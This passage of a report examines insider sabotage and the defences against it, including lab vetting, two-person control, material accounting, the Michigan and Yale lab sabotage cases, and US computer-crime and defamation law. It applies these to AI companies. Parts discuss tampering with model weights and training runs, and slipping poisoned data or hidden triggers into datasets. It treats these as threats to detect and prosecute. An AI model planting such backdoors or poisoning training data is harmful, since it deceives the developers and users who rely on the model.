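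The board also argued that heavy screening could make the country less safe. Talented young researchers could choose another field or country, leaving fewer people to develop vaccines. Those who stayed might become isolated from other scientists, which the board thought could increase the insider risk. It favored modestly improving the existing checks and having laboratory heads who knew their staff well enough to notice a change.

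Its case against the tests is strong, and a later Pentagon panel reached a similar view about predicting violence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says*, the panel warned that lists of warning signs produce many false alarms when untrained people use them, and make people reluctant to report.

The board had weaker grounds for judging existing screening to be effective. Fewer than 1 per cent of applicants failed the federal assessment, which the board took as a sign that laboratories were already turning unsuitable people away. But a check based on the wrong questions would also fail very few people. The board called the insider risk "very likely to be quite small based on history", yet nobody had briefed it on what the anthrax investigation had found about Ivins's reliability. Relying on managers to notice trouble also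 does not help if they fail to act on it. Army inspectors found that laboratory managers had ignored information that could have disqualified some staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Science Magazine Biodefense News*.

The board had complained that the same strict rules covered germs of very different danger. The government compromised in 2012 with regulations that put the most dangerous germs, including anthrax, in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must assess people's suitability before giving them access, and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and each other. Each laboratory has considerable freedom in how it judges suitability, which spares most researchers the heaviest screening but makes standards uneven.

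### Two-person control and material accounting

Under two-person control, an institution picks an act that could do serious harm, such as opening a store of uranium, and arranges the locks or software so that one person cannot complete it alone. This does not depend on knowing who is trustworthy. The second person must understand the work well enough to recognise a wrong move, which a guard watching a microbiologist fill tubes could not do.

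If the institute had applied the two-person rule at all hours in 2001, Ivins could not have worked alone at night with the flask. The rule would also have protected him if he was innocent, since a colleague could have said what he was doing there. But at the biosecurity board's public meeting, people from laboratories that had tried versions of the rule said it took a great deal of staff time, and others said small laboratories might not have enough people. The rule also fails if the two people conspire, or if the second gets bored and approves everything.

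Material accounting is meant to reveal a loss after the event. For uranium, inspectors compare what should be there with what they measure:

$$U = (B + A) - (R + E)$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the start of the period, $A$ the amount that arrived, $R$ the amount that left, $E$ the stock at the end and $U$ the amount unaccounted for. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 100, ships 80 and measures 519 at the end, $U$ is one kilogram. But if the instruments are accurate only to within two kilograms, the plant cannot tell theft from measurement error, and a patient thief can take a little at a time.

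Germs are harder to account for because they grow. Security examiners quoted in PBS's *Secret Reports* found little way to detect somebody taking a small amount from a flask, because a malicious worker could grow more. In February 2009 Ivins's institute suspended its work on select agents over a dispute about how to count containers, which the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* describes. The institute had been checking that it could find every item in its database. The Army wanted it to check that every item in its stores appeared in the database, which would reveal an unrecorded vial that the institute's check would miss.

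### Doel 4 and "not in my organisation"

In August 2014 somebody drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor in Belgium. The turbine ran without oil and was badly damaged, and the reactor stayed shut for months. Suspicion fell on people with authorised access, but the case remains unsolved.

The usual protections at a nuclear plant were little help against this sabotage. Accounting would have shown no uranium missing, because the saboteur took none. If the culprit was an insider, that person had already passed vetting. Two-person control could have helped only if it had covered the valve. A saboteur would then have needed an accomplice or an inattentive partner, and investigators would have had a witness.

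No plant can put two people beside every valve, and a rule requiring it would soon lead staff to sign for each other. Managers have to choose which equipment to cover, and it is natural to start with whatever could release radiation. The turbine stands outside the nuclear part of the plant, but damage to it was still very expensive, and somebody who knew how it worked could easily cause it. For such equipment, a lock and an alarm on the valve, with a record of who opened it, might provide much of the benefit of a second person at a fraction of the cost.

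In 2014, Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two American specialists in nuclear security, published *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which draws lessons from failures inside and outside the nuclear industry. Their first lesson is not to assume that serious insider problems are "not in my organization". One of their examples is Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, who was killed by two of her own bodyguards in 1984. Managers who believe their own staff would never betray them have little reason to pay for two-person control, and tend to explain away a colleague's strange behaviour.

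The guide also warns against relying on background checks, assuming that insiders will not conspire, and expecting staff to follow security rules because the rules exist. It tells managers to plan for limiting damage as well as preventing it. Like the 2005 study of computer sabotage, the guide is based on known disasters, so it cannot show how often any precaution fails. But a few betrayals by carefully chosen people are enough to support its main point, that careful selection does not make betrayal impossible. The biosecurity board's worry about driving good researchers away still matters when institutions decide how much to spend on the remaining risk.

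### Assets that can change without going missing

AI laboratories can easily use suspension too. A manager can remove someone's permission to alter a training run without affecting the rest of their job, and can restore it within minutes. Laboratories can also use two-person control, and AI companies have since adopted versions of it for model weights and code. But the second person has to understand the change, which is harder with a thousand lines of code than with an open valve.

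Inventory accounting needs more adaptation to protect model weights, because counting files detects neither theft nor sabotage. Copying leaves the original file in place, and a saboteur can alter the weights without changing the file's name or size. A laboratory can detect alteration by comparing the file's current hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents change, with a securely stored earlier one. Copying does not change the hash, so detecting theft depends on records of who read the file and where the data went.

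Fingerprints work for a finished model or a saved checkpoint. During training, the weights are supposed to change at every step, as a culture is supposed to grow, so a fingerprint cannot distinguish the intended change from a malicious one. Engineers could instead repeat a short stretch of training from a trusted checkpoint on separate machines and compare the results. This check takes extra computing time, and small numerical differences between machines can make untampered runs disagree. The check also fails if both runs use the same corrupted data.

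The Army's rule about vials applies directly to accounts and automated jobs. A security team that checks only the accounts on its list will miss any unlisted account a saboteur has created. To find it, the team has to start from the machines, list everything that can log in or run there, and find out who is responsible for each.

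## Spoiled experiments and reluctance to call the police, 2009 to 2014

Most university laboratories hold nothing as dangerous as anthrax, so they have no reliability programme and often no lock on the refrigerator. Experiments also often fail for ordinary reasons, so a researcher who reports sabotage has to persuade her colleagues that she did not make the mistake herself. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Yale University faced this problem, and in both cases hidden camera footage implicated a colleague. Michigan had already called the police by then, but Yale handled the matter internally.

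### Michigan, 2009 to 2011

Heather Ames was a graduate student in Theo Ross's cancer laboratory. On 12 December 2009 she ran a western blot, a routine test that shows the proteins in a sample as a pattern of bands. Four of her six samples seemed to be in the wrong order, and the same thing happened five days later. *Research integrity* (Maher, 2010), a Nature feature reposted by Redian News, reports that Ames guessed somebody had swapped the labelled lids of her culture dishes, so she began writing on the bottoms instead. After an extra protein appeared in her blots twice, she started running them overnight in her fiancé's laboratory. Close friends suggested that she was being paranoid.

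On 28 February 2010, Ames found her cells sliding off the plate, and the liquid she fed them smelled strongly of alcohol. She told Ross that somebody was sabotaging her. Some of the people Ross consulted thought Ames's experiments were going badly and she wanted someone to blame, but Ross took the complaint to the university's office of regulatory affairs anyway. The two officials in charge there had never dealt with anything like it. On 9 March, after two more spiked bottles, the office called the university police.

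The police interrogated Ames twice and gave her a lie-detector test before they investigated anyone else. They had some reason to suspect her, because she had access to all the materials and had discovered every incident herself. But a camera would have tested whether she or someone else was responsible, and the police could have installed one in March without deciding whom to suspect.

They installed two cameras on 18 April, 40 days after the call. One covered the cold room and the other the refrigerator where Ames kept her culture medium. The next morning she found that somebody had spiked the medium again. The recording showed Vipul Bhrigu, an amiable postdoctoral researcher who had joined the laboratory a year earlier, taking a spray bottle of ethanol to the refrigerator. He rummaged inside for 46 seconds with his back to the camera, and Ross could not be sure what he was doing. When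 an officer told Bhrigu about the cameras, he confessed to sabotaging Ames's work since February. He later said he had been jealous of others moving ahead and wanted to slow them down. He denied any part in the incidents of December and January.

Bhrigu pleaded guilty to malicious destruction of personal property, a misdemeanour. In July 2010 the judge told him she had been inclined to send him to jail, but she gave him six months' probation and 40 hours of community service. She ordered him to have a psychiatric evaluation and pay about $8,800 for materials and $600 in fees and fines. Ross had also listed wasted salaries and a quarter of the laboratory's reagents as losses, which brought the possible bill to $72,000. The court planned to settle the final amount in September, but Bhrigu left for India before the hearing. He said his visa had depended on having a job.

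The federal government was slower to act. The US definition of research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and Maher thought it probably would not apply to Bhrigu. But the Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2011) concluded that he had knowingly tampered with materials in five blot experiments and switched the labels on four culture dishes. Those findings seem to include the kind of tampering that Ames had noticed in December and Bhrigu had denied. Waters and Grant (2011), in *Two counts of misconduct*, explain that by altering the experiments, he had altered the record of data. The argument is a little strained, because falsification normally means misreporting one's own results, and here an honest student would have recorded the false results. The Embassy of Good Science's *Sabotage and the Federal Definition of Research Misconduct*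 describes a 2014 paper by Lisa Rasmussen that discusses whether the definition suited the case and what might replace it.

The dispute has practical consequences because the office can bar people from federal research money for a time, and it publishes its findings where future employers can look them up. It acted in this case because the National Cancer Institute had paid for the research. It would normally have no jurisdiction over an engineer who sabotaged a privately funded AI model.

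Ames lost five or six months. The laboratory also had to repeat everything Bhrigu had done in his year there and check or throw away the reagents he had used. An AI company should expect similar work after a saboteur confesses. Engineers would have to check his ordinary code and data as well as the changes he admitted to, because they could not trust him about which parts he had left alone.

### Yale, 2011 to 2014

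Magdalena Koziol joined Antonio Giraldez's genetics laboratory at Yale in June 2011 to study the early development of zebrafish. Her fish began dying the next month. She checked her procedures repeatedly, then divided the fish into two groups and put her initials on only one. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Poisoned lab fish lead to lawsuit*, the labelled fish died and the unlabelled ones lived.

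This was a good test because disease, bad water or poor technique should have killed fish in both groups, whereas a person targeting Koziol's fish would go by the label. It could not show who was responsible, or rule out Koziol herself, but it gave the university a reason to investigate before anyone had a suspect. An AI team could do something similar by running the same short training job twice, once under the usual project name and once under a name that nobody connects with the project. If only the job with the usual name keeps failing, faulty chips become a less likely explanation. A saboteur with administrator rights might notice the duplicate, so the team would have to keep it secret.

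Yale approved a hidden camera in January 2012. Koziol's lawsuit alleges that it recorded another postdoctoral researcher, Polloneal Ocbina, poisoning the fish, and that he admitted it when Yale confronted him. He left on 8 March. Yale has acknowledged the attacks and said that it dismissed the culprit immediately. Ocbina's lawyer said only that Koziol would have to prove her allegations in court. Koziol never filed a criminal complaint because, her lawyer said, she was counting on Yale and Giraldez to put things right.

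According to Koziol's complaint, Giraldez called a laboratory meeting the next morning, explained what had happened, and threatened staff with legal consequences if they talked about it. Koziol says he also forbade her to tell the organisation funding her fellowship, which required regular progress reports, and refused to give her any document showing that somebody had poisoned her fish. This left her with no official explanation for more than nine months of missing results. She alleges that Giraldez then criticised her for the lack of results, left her name off an article and threatened to dismiss her. In February 2013 he told her that he would not renew her fellowship. She returned to Cambridge, where she had taken her doctorate, and went seven months without funding, according to The NJ Employment Law Firm Blog's *Former Post-Doctoral Student Files Lawsuit Against University, Supervisor,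 and Fellow*.

In February 2014 she sued Yale, Giraldez and Ocbina. Yale called her claims "factually distorted and legally baseless". It said that Giraldez had promptly informed the National Institutes of Health and the laboratory, and that he had asked staff not to discuss the dismissal because Connecticut law protects some employment information. A Yale spokesman told Yale Daily News that neither an internal grievance panel nor the Office of Research Integrity had found Giraldez or the university at fault. But according to the law firm's summary of the complaint, the panel decided that they had acted appropriately except for failing to document the sabotage.

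If the summary is right, that exception supports the most practical part of Koziol's case. A duty of confidentiality might explain why Yale would not discuss a former employee, but it does not obviously explain why Yale could not give Koziol a letter saying that an unnamed person had destroyed her experiments. When Yale Alumni Magazine asked which law stopped her from discussing the sabotage, the university declined to comment.

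Koziol rejected a settlement offer from Yale in early 2014. It is unclear how the lawsuit ended, so her allegations about Giraldez remain unproven.

### How often employers involve the police

Nobody has firm figures on sabotage in research. Maher's conversations with researchers and misconduct experts suggested that most cases go unreported. Christine Boesz, a former inspector-general of the US National Science Foundation, told him that most universities she knew would have been less responsive than Michigan.

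The best-known figures on how employers in general handle insider incidents come from annual surveys that CSO, a magazine for security professionals, ran with the Secret Service, CERT and various sponsors. The *Cybercrime Survey Collection* from SEI, the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT, covers editions from 2004 to 2016. CSO's *2010 CyberSecurity Watch Survey* (2010) found that organisations dealt with 72 per cent of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. CSO's *2011 CyberSecurity Watch Survey* (2011) put the figure at 70 per cent. The trade site Channel Insider quoted 75 per cent from the 2014 edition, and SEI's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017) reported that organisations still tended to resolve incidents internally.

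| Edition | Period covered | Responses | Insider incidents kept internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | August 2008 to July 2009 | 523 | 72% |
| 2011 | August 2009 to July 2010 | 607 | 70% |
| 2014 | About the previous 12 months | About 500 | 75%, as quoted by Channel Insider |
| 2016 | 2015 | About 400 | Most, with a slight rise in outside handling |

These differences are too small to show a trend. The 2010 and 2011 editions each state a margin of error of four percentage points, but the true margin is probably larger. CSO invited its own readers and members of the Secret Service's crime task forces to take part, so the respondents were not a random sample of employers. People who already work with the Secret Service may be more willing than most to call the police, in which case the true share of incidents kept internal would be higher than the surveys found. Only 49 per cent of respondents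 in 2010 personally took part in decisions about referral, so many of the others may have been guessing.

The surveys also say little about sabotage in particular. "Insider incidents" included theft and unauthorised access, which were more common. In the 2010 survey, 60 per cent of respondents had experienced a security event, and 10 per cent of those reported sabotage by an insider:

$$523 \times 0.60 \times 0.10 \approx 31$$

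Only about 31 organisations in the survey had knowingly suffered sabotage. Employers might call the police more often after sabotage than after an employee looks at a forbidden file, but the overall percentage doesn't show whether they do. That percentage also excludes undetected incidents, which a Deloitte executive quoted in the 2010 survey thought made up most cybercrimes.

Still, the surveys are a useful correction to the 2005 study of computer saboteurs, most of whom faced charges. An employer that reads only about prosecuted cases will overestimate how often other employers call the police.

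The figures are now at least ten years old, and more recent surveys often ask about something else. For its *2025 State of Cybersecurity Report* (2025), ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, asked its members about their main worries after a breach but did not measure how often they refer an insider to the police.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Lack of evidence is a common explanation for handling incidents internally. In the 2016 edition, 31 per cent of organisations said they could not identify the person behind an incident, and a quarter said they had too little information for legal action. SEI reported that the reasons for internal handling had barely changed from the year before. Channel Insider also attributed the 2014 figure to a lack of evidence, though its sentence does not distinguish between crimes that employers do not report and crimes that prosecutors do not pursue.

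A victim with a weak case has good reason not to name a suspect but should still report the damage, because the police can gather evidence that an employer cannot. In the Omega case, a Secret Service agent with a warrant found backup tapes at Tim Lloyd's house after Lloyd's manager had asked for them without success. The police may still decline a weak case, so the employer has to preserve its records either way. Few employers seem ready to do this well. Only 49 per cent of organisations in the 2016 edition had a formal plan for responding to insiders, and Governance Intelligence's *Firms' security programs lag cyber criminals' prowess, says survey* (2014) reported much the same two years earlier.

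An employer may also decide that the loss is too small to justify months of interviews and hearings. This seems fair when the damage is repaired, the culprit is known and nothing suggests that it will happen again. But first estimates tend to be low. The materials in Ames's case cost about $8,800, roughly an eighth of the court's figure, which included salaries. At an AI company, most of the loss would likewise be computing time and the hours engineers spent looking for a nonexistent bug. Early losses can also be small because the saboteur is still testing what works, as Lloyd apparently was months before his code deleted anything important.

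Publicity worries employers more. In ACC's survey, 70 per cent of in-house lawyers named damage to reputation as a top concern after a breach, down from 81 per cent in 2015. The question covered breaches in general, though, and customers have more reason to be angry about a leak of their own data than about a ruined experiment. Yale's quiet approach kept the fish out of the news for about two years. Then the lawsuit brought coverage from the Associated Press and others, and a Nobel laureate, John Gurdon, urged Koziol's funder to withhold support from Yale if the university could not explain itself. The case shows that a wronged employee can end the secrecy whenever she chooses, but it does not prove that silence usually backfires, because the cases that stayed secret are missing from the record.

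Nearly as many respondents to the ACC survey, 61 per cent, worried about being liable to people whose data had been exposed. Sabotage of a training run or a cell culture rarely exposes personal data, so a lawsuit is more likely to come from a suspect who claims to have been falsely accused. An employer can reduce that risk by reporting what happened and which account was involved, and leaving the conclusion to investigators. Keeping quiet has legal risks too. In her suit, Koziol objected to how Yale treated her after the culprit had left.

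The strongest objection to calling the police may be that the victim loses control. Once prosecutors have a case, the victim cannot simply end it and has little say over the pace or the choice of suspect. Michigan waited 40 days for cameras while the police questioned the person who had complained. A civil suit leaves more of these decisions with the employer. In 2024 ByteDance sued the intern it accused of sabotage, whereas OpenAI referred its case to the FBI in October 2026. Private inquiries can also be slow. At Yale, about eight months passed between the first deaths and the culprit's departure, although Koziol spent part of that time checking her own methods.

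Control matters most when an institution needs to keep working during the investigation. A laboratory can leave a bottle of medium in the refrigerator as bait, but an AI company may be paying for thousands of chips that would sit idle. Before handing over a case, the company should ask investigators which machines they need untouched and for how long, and offer copies of logs and checkpoints so that engineers can restart elsewhere. The police may refuse, but these terms are easier to discuss before anyone has promised a release date.

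Employers also fear that a prosecution will expose their secrets. San Francisco's prosecutors exposed the city's passwords in the Terry Childs case, and an AI company would worry about exposing its training methods. The risk is smaller if the suspect pleads guilty, as Bhrigu did, because there is no trial. It also depends on what prosecutors must prove. They may be able to use access logs and invoices for computing time to prove that somebody deleted a checkpoint, without explaining how the model learned. The fear is reasonable if somebody made a subtle change to the training data, which would be harder to explain without revealing more.

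The last common reason is sympathy. Bhrigu was likeable and sorry, and his pregnant wife sat beside him at sentencing. A manager may feel that losing a job is punishment enough for a jealous young colleague. The court was not especially harsh, though losing his right to stay in the country may have mattered more than the probation. Sympathy is a decent motive, but managers feel it most easily for people they know and like, and the victim may be a student with less standing or someone who has spent months complaining about failed experiments. Managers should at least ask the victim before deciding to be lenient.

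### Costs to other people

Many of these reasons make sense for the institution but leave someone else to bear the harm. Victims are often harmed most by having no explanation for their lost work. Ames could point to a guilty plea and later to a federal finding, but Koziol says she had nothing to show her funder. Even without calling the police, any employer can write a short statement of what happened, how long it lasted and what it destroyed. An engineer whose training runs failed for three months because of sabotage would need such a statement before her next performance review, or she might be dismissed for failures she didn't cause.

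The next employer is easier to forget, because it has no part in the decision. Suppose an institution expects referral to cost it $150,000 in lawyers and staff time and to recover $60,000 from the culprit. On its own accounts, it should stay quiet. But suppose also that the culprit has a 10 per cent chance of doing $2 million of damage in his next job, and that a prosecution would reduce this to 4 per cent by warning employers or deterring him. Then the total benefit is

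$$\$60{,}000 + (0.10 - 0.04) \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$180{,}000$$

which is more than the cost. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often saboteurs repeat themselves. They only show how a sensible decision for one institution can be a bad one for the field.

Prosecution does not automatically warn other employers, either. After Bhrigu left Michigan, the University of Toledo, where he had earned his doctorate, rehired him because he said he had disagreed with Ross. Toledo learned the truth only when Ross called Bhrigu's old supervisor there after the guilty plea, and it let him go in July. The plea made that call easier because Ross could report a matter of public record. A manager who had quietly dismissed someone after an internal inquiry would be more nervous about saying why.

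People wrongly suspected can suffer whether or not the police are involved. Michigan's police interrogated an innocent student twice, and the FBI pursued Steven Hatfill for years over the anthrax letters. But an unsolved case also leaves everyone with access under some suspicion, and in Ross's small laboratory that was only a handful of people. During the investigation, Ross stopped wanting to take on students or staff, and even wondered whether she was sabotaging Ames herself without knowing it. The recording and confession cleared the rest of the laboratory. If an inquiry finds no culprit, the institution should tell the people it has cleared, in writing if they ask, and anyone who heard the accusation.

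## What the law allows an institution to do to a suspect, 2017 to 2021

Prosecuting an employee for deleting a company's files is harder than prosecuting an outsider, because the employee was allowed into the system and may have deleted files every week as part of the job. Prosecutors have to show which deletions the employer did not want, often without a written rule to cite. Two US court decisions, in 2017 and 2021, made clear that valid access does not excuse sabotage, but that misusing valid access is not in itself a federal computer crime. Neither decision gave employers new power over a suspect, and a company that carelessly accuses, monitors or holds someone may itself become a defendant.

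### Access and damage in US law

The main US statute on computer crime is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its access offence covers people who obtain information by entering a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. A person exceeds their access by using a permitted login to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

The damage offence covers anyone who knowingly sends a program, code or command and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization". The Act defines damage as anything that leaves data, software or a system less intact or less available. The victim can also sue for compensation under the Act without waiting for a prosecutor.

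### Michael Thomas's weekend

Michael Thomas ran IT operations at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company, and could change any setting on its network. *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (Costa, 2017), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, describes what he did after the company fired his friend in the IT department. Between Friday evening and Monday morning, he deleted 625 files of backup history and destroyed the virtual machine that backed up one server. He also entered false contact details so that colleagues would not receive fault alerts, and diverted executives' email to an outside account.

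He also got into the office with a colleague's credentials. There he left his resignation letter and planted a small logic bomb, a changed setting that would cut off remote access the next time somebody restarted the system. Repairs cost more than $130,000.

Thomas argued that nothing he did to the system could be "without authorization", because the company had authorised him to damage it. His job included deleting data and taking systems offline, and both are "damage" as the Act defines it because they impair availability. He relied on earlier cases about access, in which courts had said that a person acts without authorisation only if he has no right to use the computer at all.

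The court accepted most of this for the sake of argument but rejected the last step. The access cases distinguish outsiders from insiders because that part of the Act does, but the damage offence makes no such distinction. Congress had also said in 1996 that it meant the offence to cover "malicious insiders". Thomas's reading would let any employee who sometimes deleted files wreck the whole network without committing the offence. The court held that the offence applies when someone had no permission for "that particular act of damage". It suggested looking at the "expected norms of intended use" where permission is unclear.

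ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, and nobody put its employee handbook in evidence. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a company witness testified that no one had permission to delete valuable data. The court thought no reasonable employee could have believed otherwise. Thomas didn't believe he had permission either. Before the FBI contacted him, he told his friend that he might have broken the law, and named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the friend asked which one.

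He fled to Brazil two days before a grand jury met to consider charges and surrendered nearly three years later. The trial judge sentenced him to the four months he had already served, three years of supervised release and $131,391 in restitution.

### Van Buren and the misuse of valid access

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a number plate in return for about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI sting. Department rules banned personal use of the database, so a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

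In *Van Buren v. United States* (Barrett, 2021), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 19-783*). Under the majority's reading, an employee commits the offence if he gets into a folder that is closed to him, but not if he opens a folder he is allowed to open for a bad reason. The majority was unwilling to accept the government's broader reading, which would have made criminals of millions of people, including employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

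The access offence applies only if the area or information is completely off limits to the person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A footnote in the Supreme Court's opinion left open whether a written rule can put something off limits or whether only a technical barrier can. Until a court decides, an employer would be unwise to rely on a written rule. If an AI company asks everyone on a project not to open certain folders but doesn't block them from doing so, the access offence may not protect those folders.

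The decision did not narrow the damage offence. Barrett noted that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files, and that Van Buren's search had not impaired anything.

### How far this reaches sabotage of a model

Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors would use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against most insiders who subvert a model, and the Economic Espionage Act where a foreign government is involved. But as far as they know, using the computer fraud law against staff who subvert a model through their legitimate access "remains legally untested". In the Thomas decision, the court answered part of the question by holding that general permission to alter a system does not excuse unauthorised damage to it. However, Thomas attacked backups and network settings, not a model. The table applies both decisions to a hypothetical engineer.

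| What the engineer does | Access offence | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a closed folder with a colleague's password | Applies | Does not apply if he changes nothing |
| Copies model weights he may open, and sells them | Does not apply after Van Buren | Does not apply, though trade secret law may |
| Deletes checkpoints that his account can delete | Does not apply | Applies on the reasoning in Thomas |
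| Slips bad examples into a dataset he edits daily | Does not apply | Probably applies, but untested |

Deleting checkpoints is close to what Thomas did, and the loss would rarely be too small for a felony charge. The damage offence is normally a felony once losses reach $5,000 in a year. In the hypothetical training run, with 8,000 chips at two dollars an hour each, repeating 19 minutes of work would cost that much.

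Sabotage of a dataset is harder to prosecute, because a model trained on bad examples was never in good condition and a defence lawyer could say that nobody impaired it. Prosecutors might do better to charge damage to the dataset. They would also have to address whether damage must include some harm, a disagreement that Costa mentions but does not resolve. One federal court in New York looked for "an unwanted characteristic" in the system. A hidden trigger would seem to qualify even if the model worked as well as before.

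Norms are also less clear in research than in network administration. No administrator is supposed to destroy the backups, but AI researchers routinely damage models on purpose to learn how they work. The Anthropic experiment with 250 malicious documents would have been sabotage if somebody had done it secretly to a model meant for customers. A company that requires researchers to record such experiments beforehand therefore gives a court evidence for telling research from sabotage.

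Intent may be the hardest element to prove. An insider is guilty of the damage offence only if he meant to cause damage, and an engineer who loosened a data filter can say he expected the change to help. Thomas made intent easy to prove by telling the FBI that he wanted to make his replacement's job harder. A careful saboteur would not admit this, and without messages or a confession, prosecutors might have only a pattern of changes that always hurt the same project.

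The Fifth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and many AI companies are in California. The case also concerned an employee who plainly acted without management's approval. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. If a chief executive orders engineers to plant a secret loyalty in a model, it is unclear who has refused permission, though the board might say it never gave any.

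British law is broader in that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 can make a person guilty of an unauthorised act that impairs a computer even if he was only reckless about the impairment. Liability also depends on whether he had consent for the act itself, a test similar to the one the court used in Thomas. A 2013 directive requires EU countries to criminalise intentional damage to data done without right.

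### Tesla and Martin Tripp

Martin Tripp joined Tesla's battery factory in Nevada in October 2017 as a lead process technician. He came to believe that his assembly line was wasting far too much material, and complained to his managers and twice to Elon Musk, the chief executive. Managers disciplined him at least three times over conflicts with coworkers, according to the federal district court in Nevada (*Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp*, 2020).

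On 27 May 2018 he emailed several reporters and asked to stay anonymous. He told them that waste was much higher than Tesla had disclosed, that the company was further from its target of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week than Musk had claimed, and that rushed production had caused safety problems such as smoking batteries. Business Insider published two articles based partly on his information.

Tesla's security staff checked the articles against the audit logs of the factory's computer system and came to suspect Tripp. They interviewed him on 14 and 15 June. He denied being the source, then admitted it. Late on 17 June, Musk emailed every employee about an unnamed colleague's "extensive and damaging sabotage". Tesla dismissed Tripp on 19 June and sued him the next day.

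That afternoon, someone claiming to be a friend of Tripp's called Tesla's call centre in Las Vegas and said that Tripp was volatile and heavily armed. Tesla told the police, which was plainly right given what it knew. But Musk also told a Guardian reporter about the call, and a Tesla spokesperson told the paper that Tripp had been coming to "shoot the place up", a phrase the court later treated as a fake quotation. The police found Tripp at a casino hotel in Reno, crying and shaken. At 7:19 p.m. they told Tesla that he was not a threat, but Tesla's press staff sent the statement to more reporters over the next two days.

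Fortune (2018) could not determine who the caller was or whether the person knew Tripp. The sheriff, Gerald Antinoro, said his information "came from inside the company", according to BloombergQuint's *Tesla's Phantom Shooter*. Tripp said he had never made a threat and called Tesla's claims "absurd", according to a Washington Post report relayed by NDTV in *Lawyers of Elon Musk's Tesla said Martin Tripp was disgruntled*. *Tesla Ex-Employee Who Says He's a Whistleblower Countersues Company for Defamation* (Fleishman, 2018) reported that Tripp countersued on 31 July.

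Tripp admitted taking confidential information from Tesla and giving it to a reporter, and said he had known he was not allowed to. Tesla did not show that he had damaged anything. Musk's email accused him of changing the factory system's code, but the evidence was that he had written database queries to produce reports. Judge Miranda Du thought Musk's claim was "perhaps not precisely true". Under this report's definitions, Tripp was a leaker rather than a saboteur.

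The judge also rejected Tesla's largest claim, for about $167 million. Tesla's expert had reached that figure by multiplying two brief falls in the share price, of 20 and 78 cents, by 170.52 million shares. He conceded that he could not say the articles had caused the falls, and the price had recovered by the next trading day. The judge did let Tesla pursue $261,919 for the cost of its investigation.

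Tripp argued that he could not have broken Nevada's computer crimes law because he was allowed to see the data. Judge Du disagreed because the Nevada statute also bans unauthorised use and disclosure. Nine months later, the Supreme Court interpreted the federal access offence as Tripp had interpreted Nevada's law. A leaker who is not liable under the federal computer statute may therefore still be liable under a state one.

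Tesla and Tripp settled in November 2020, before any trial. According to Chiem (2020), in *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud*, Tripp agreed to pay $400,000, received nothing on his counterclaims, and acknowledged that an investment firm betting against Tesla's shares had funded them. He did not contest that he had broken trade secret law, the Nevada computer law and his employment agreement. Burnson (2020), in *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up*, described this as an admission, which is slightly stronger than not contesting the claims.

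Tripp also owed a $25,000 sanction. During the case he had linked to confidential documents on Twitter, and a judge told him she had "never seen anything like it", BNN Bloomberg reported. No court decided whether he was right about the waste or the batteries.

### Calling someone a saboteur

Tripp lost his defamation claim, but that is little reassurance for other employers. In Nevada, as in most of the United States, he had to show that Tesla had made a false and damaging statement about him to someone else, without legal privilege and at least negligently. Du held that "sabotage" was at most hyperbole, because Musk's email essentially meant that someone had harmed the company's reputation. She also held that Tesla's statements about the threat were true, because Tesla had received a report of one.

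She also held Tripp to a stricter standard. He had become a public figure in a public controversy by writing to reporters about it, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that Tesla either knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true.

An engineer suspected of corrupting a training run would usually not have spoken to the press, so in a defamation suit she would be a private person who needs to prove only negligence. If her employer emailed the whole staff that she had sabotaged the run, readers would take it as a statement of fact, and the employer would have difficulty defending it as hyperbole. Many US states give some protection to honest reports to the police and to colleagues who need to know, but an email to every employee is harder to defend on that ground.

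English law protects employers less. The claimant must show serious harm to her reputation, but the employer then has to prove that the statement was true, and public figures do not have to prove malice. Someone who repeats an allegation generally has to prove that the allegation itself is true. Tesla's answer that it had received a call would probably not have been enough in London, at least for the statements it sent after the police had cleared the suspect.

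### Dismissal and monitoring

Most US states let an employer dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason. The employer still cannot discriminate, break a contract that promises a fair process, or punish a disclosure that whistleblower law protects. Tripp did not challenge his dismissal in the lawsuit.

In Britain, an employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal. The tribunal asks whether the employer honestly believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds and investigated properly. The employer does not have to prove sabotage, but it can lose if it skipped the disciplinary hearing, even if the employee was responsible. Many EU countries also require a good reason for dismissal. Suspension on full pay, which biology laboratories use for staff under strain, gives the employer time to investigate.

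Tesla found Tripp through its own system's logs, which is legally about the safest kind of monitoring. US law generally lets an employer read messages stored on its own servers, especially if it has told staff that it may. It does not let the employer log in to an employee's private email, even if she left the password saved on a work laptop. Federal law also restricts the interception of calls and messages in transit, and some states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent to a recording.

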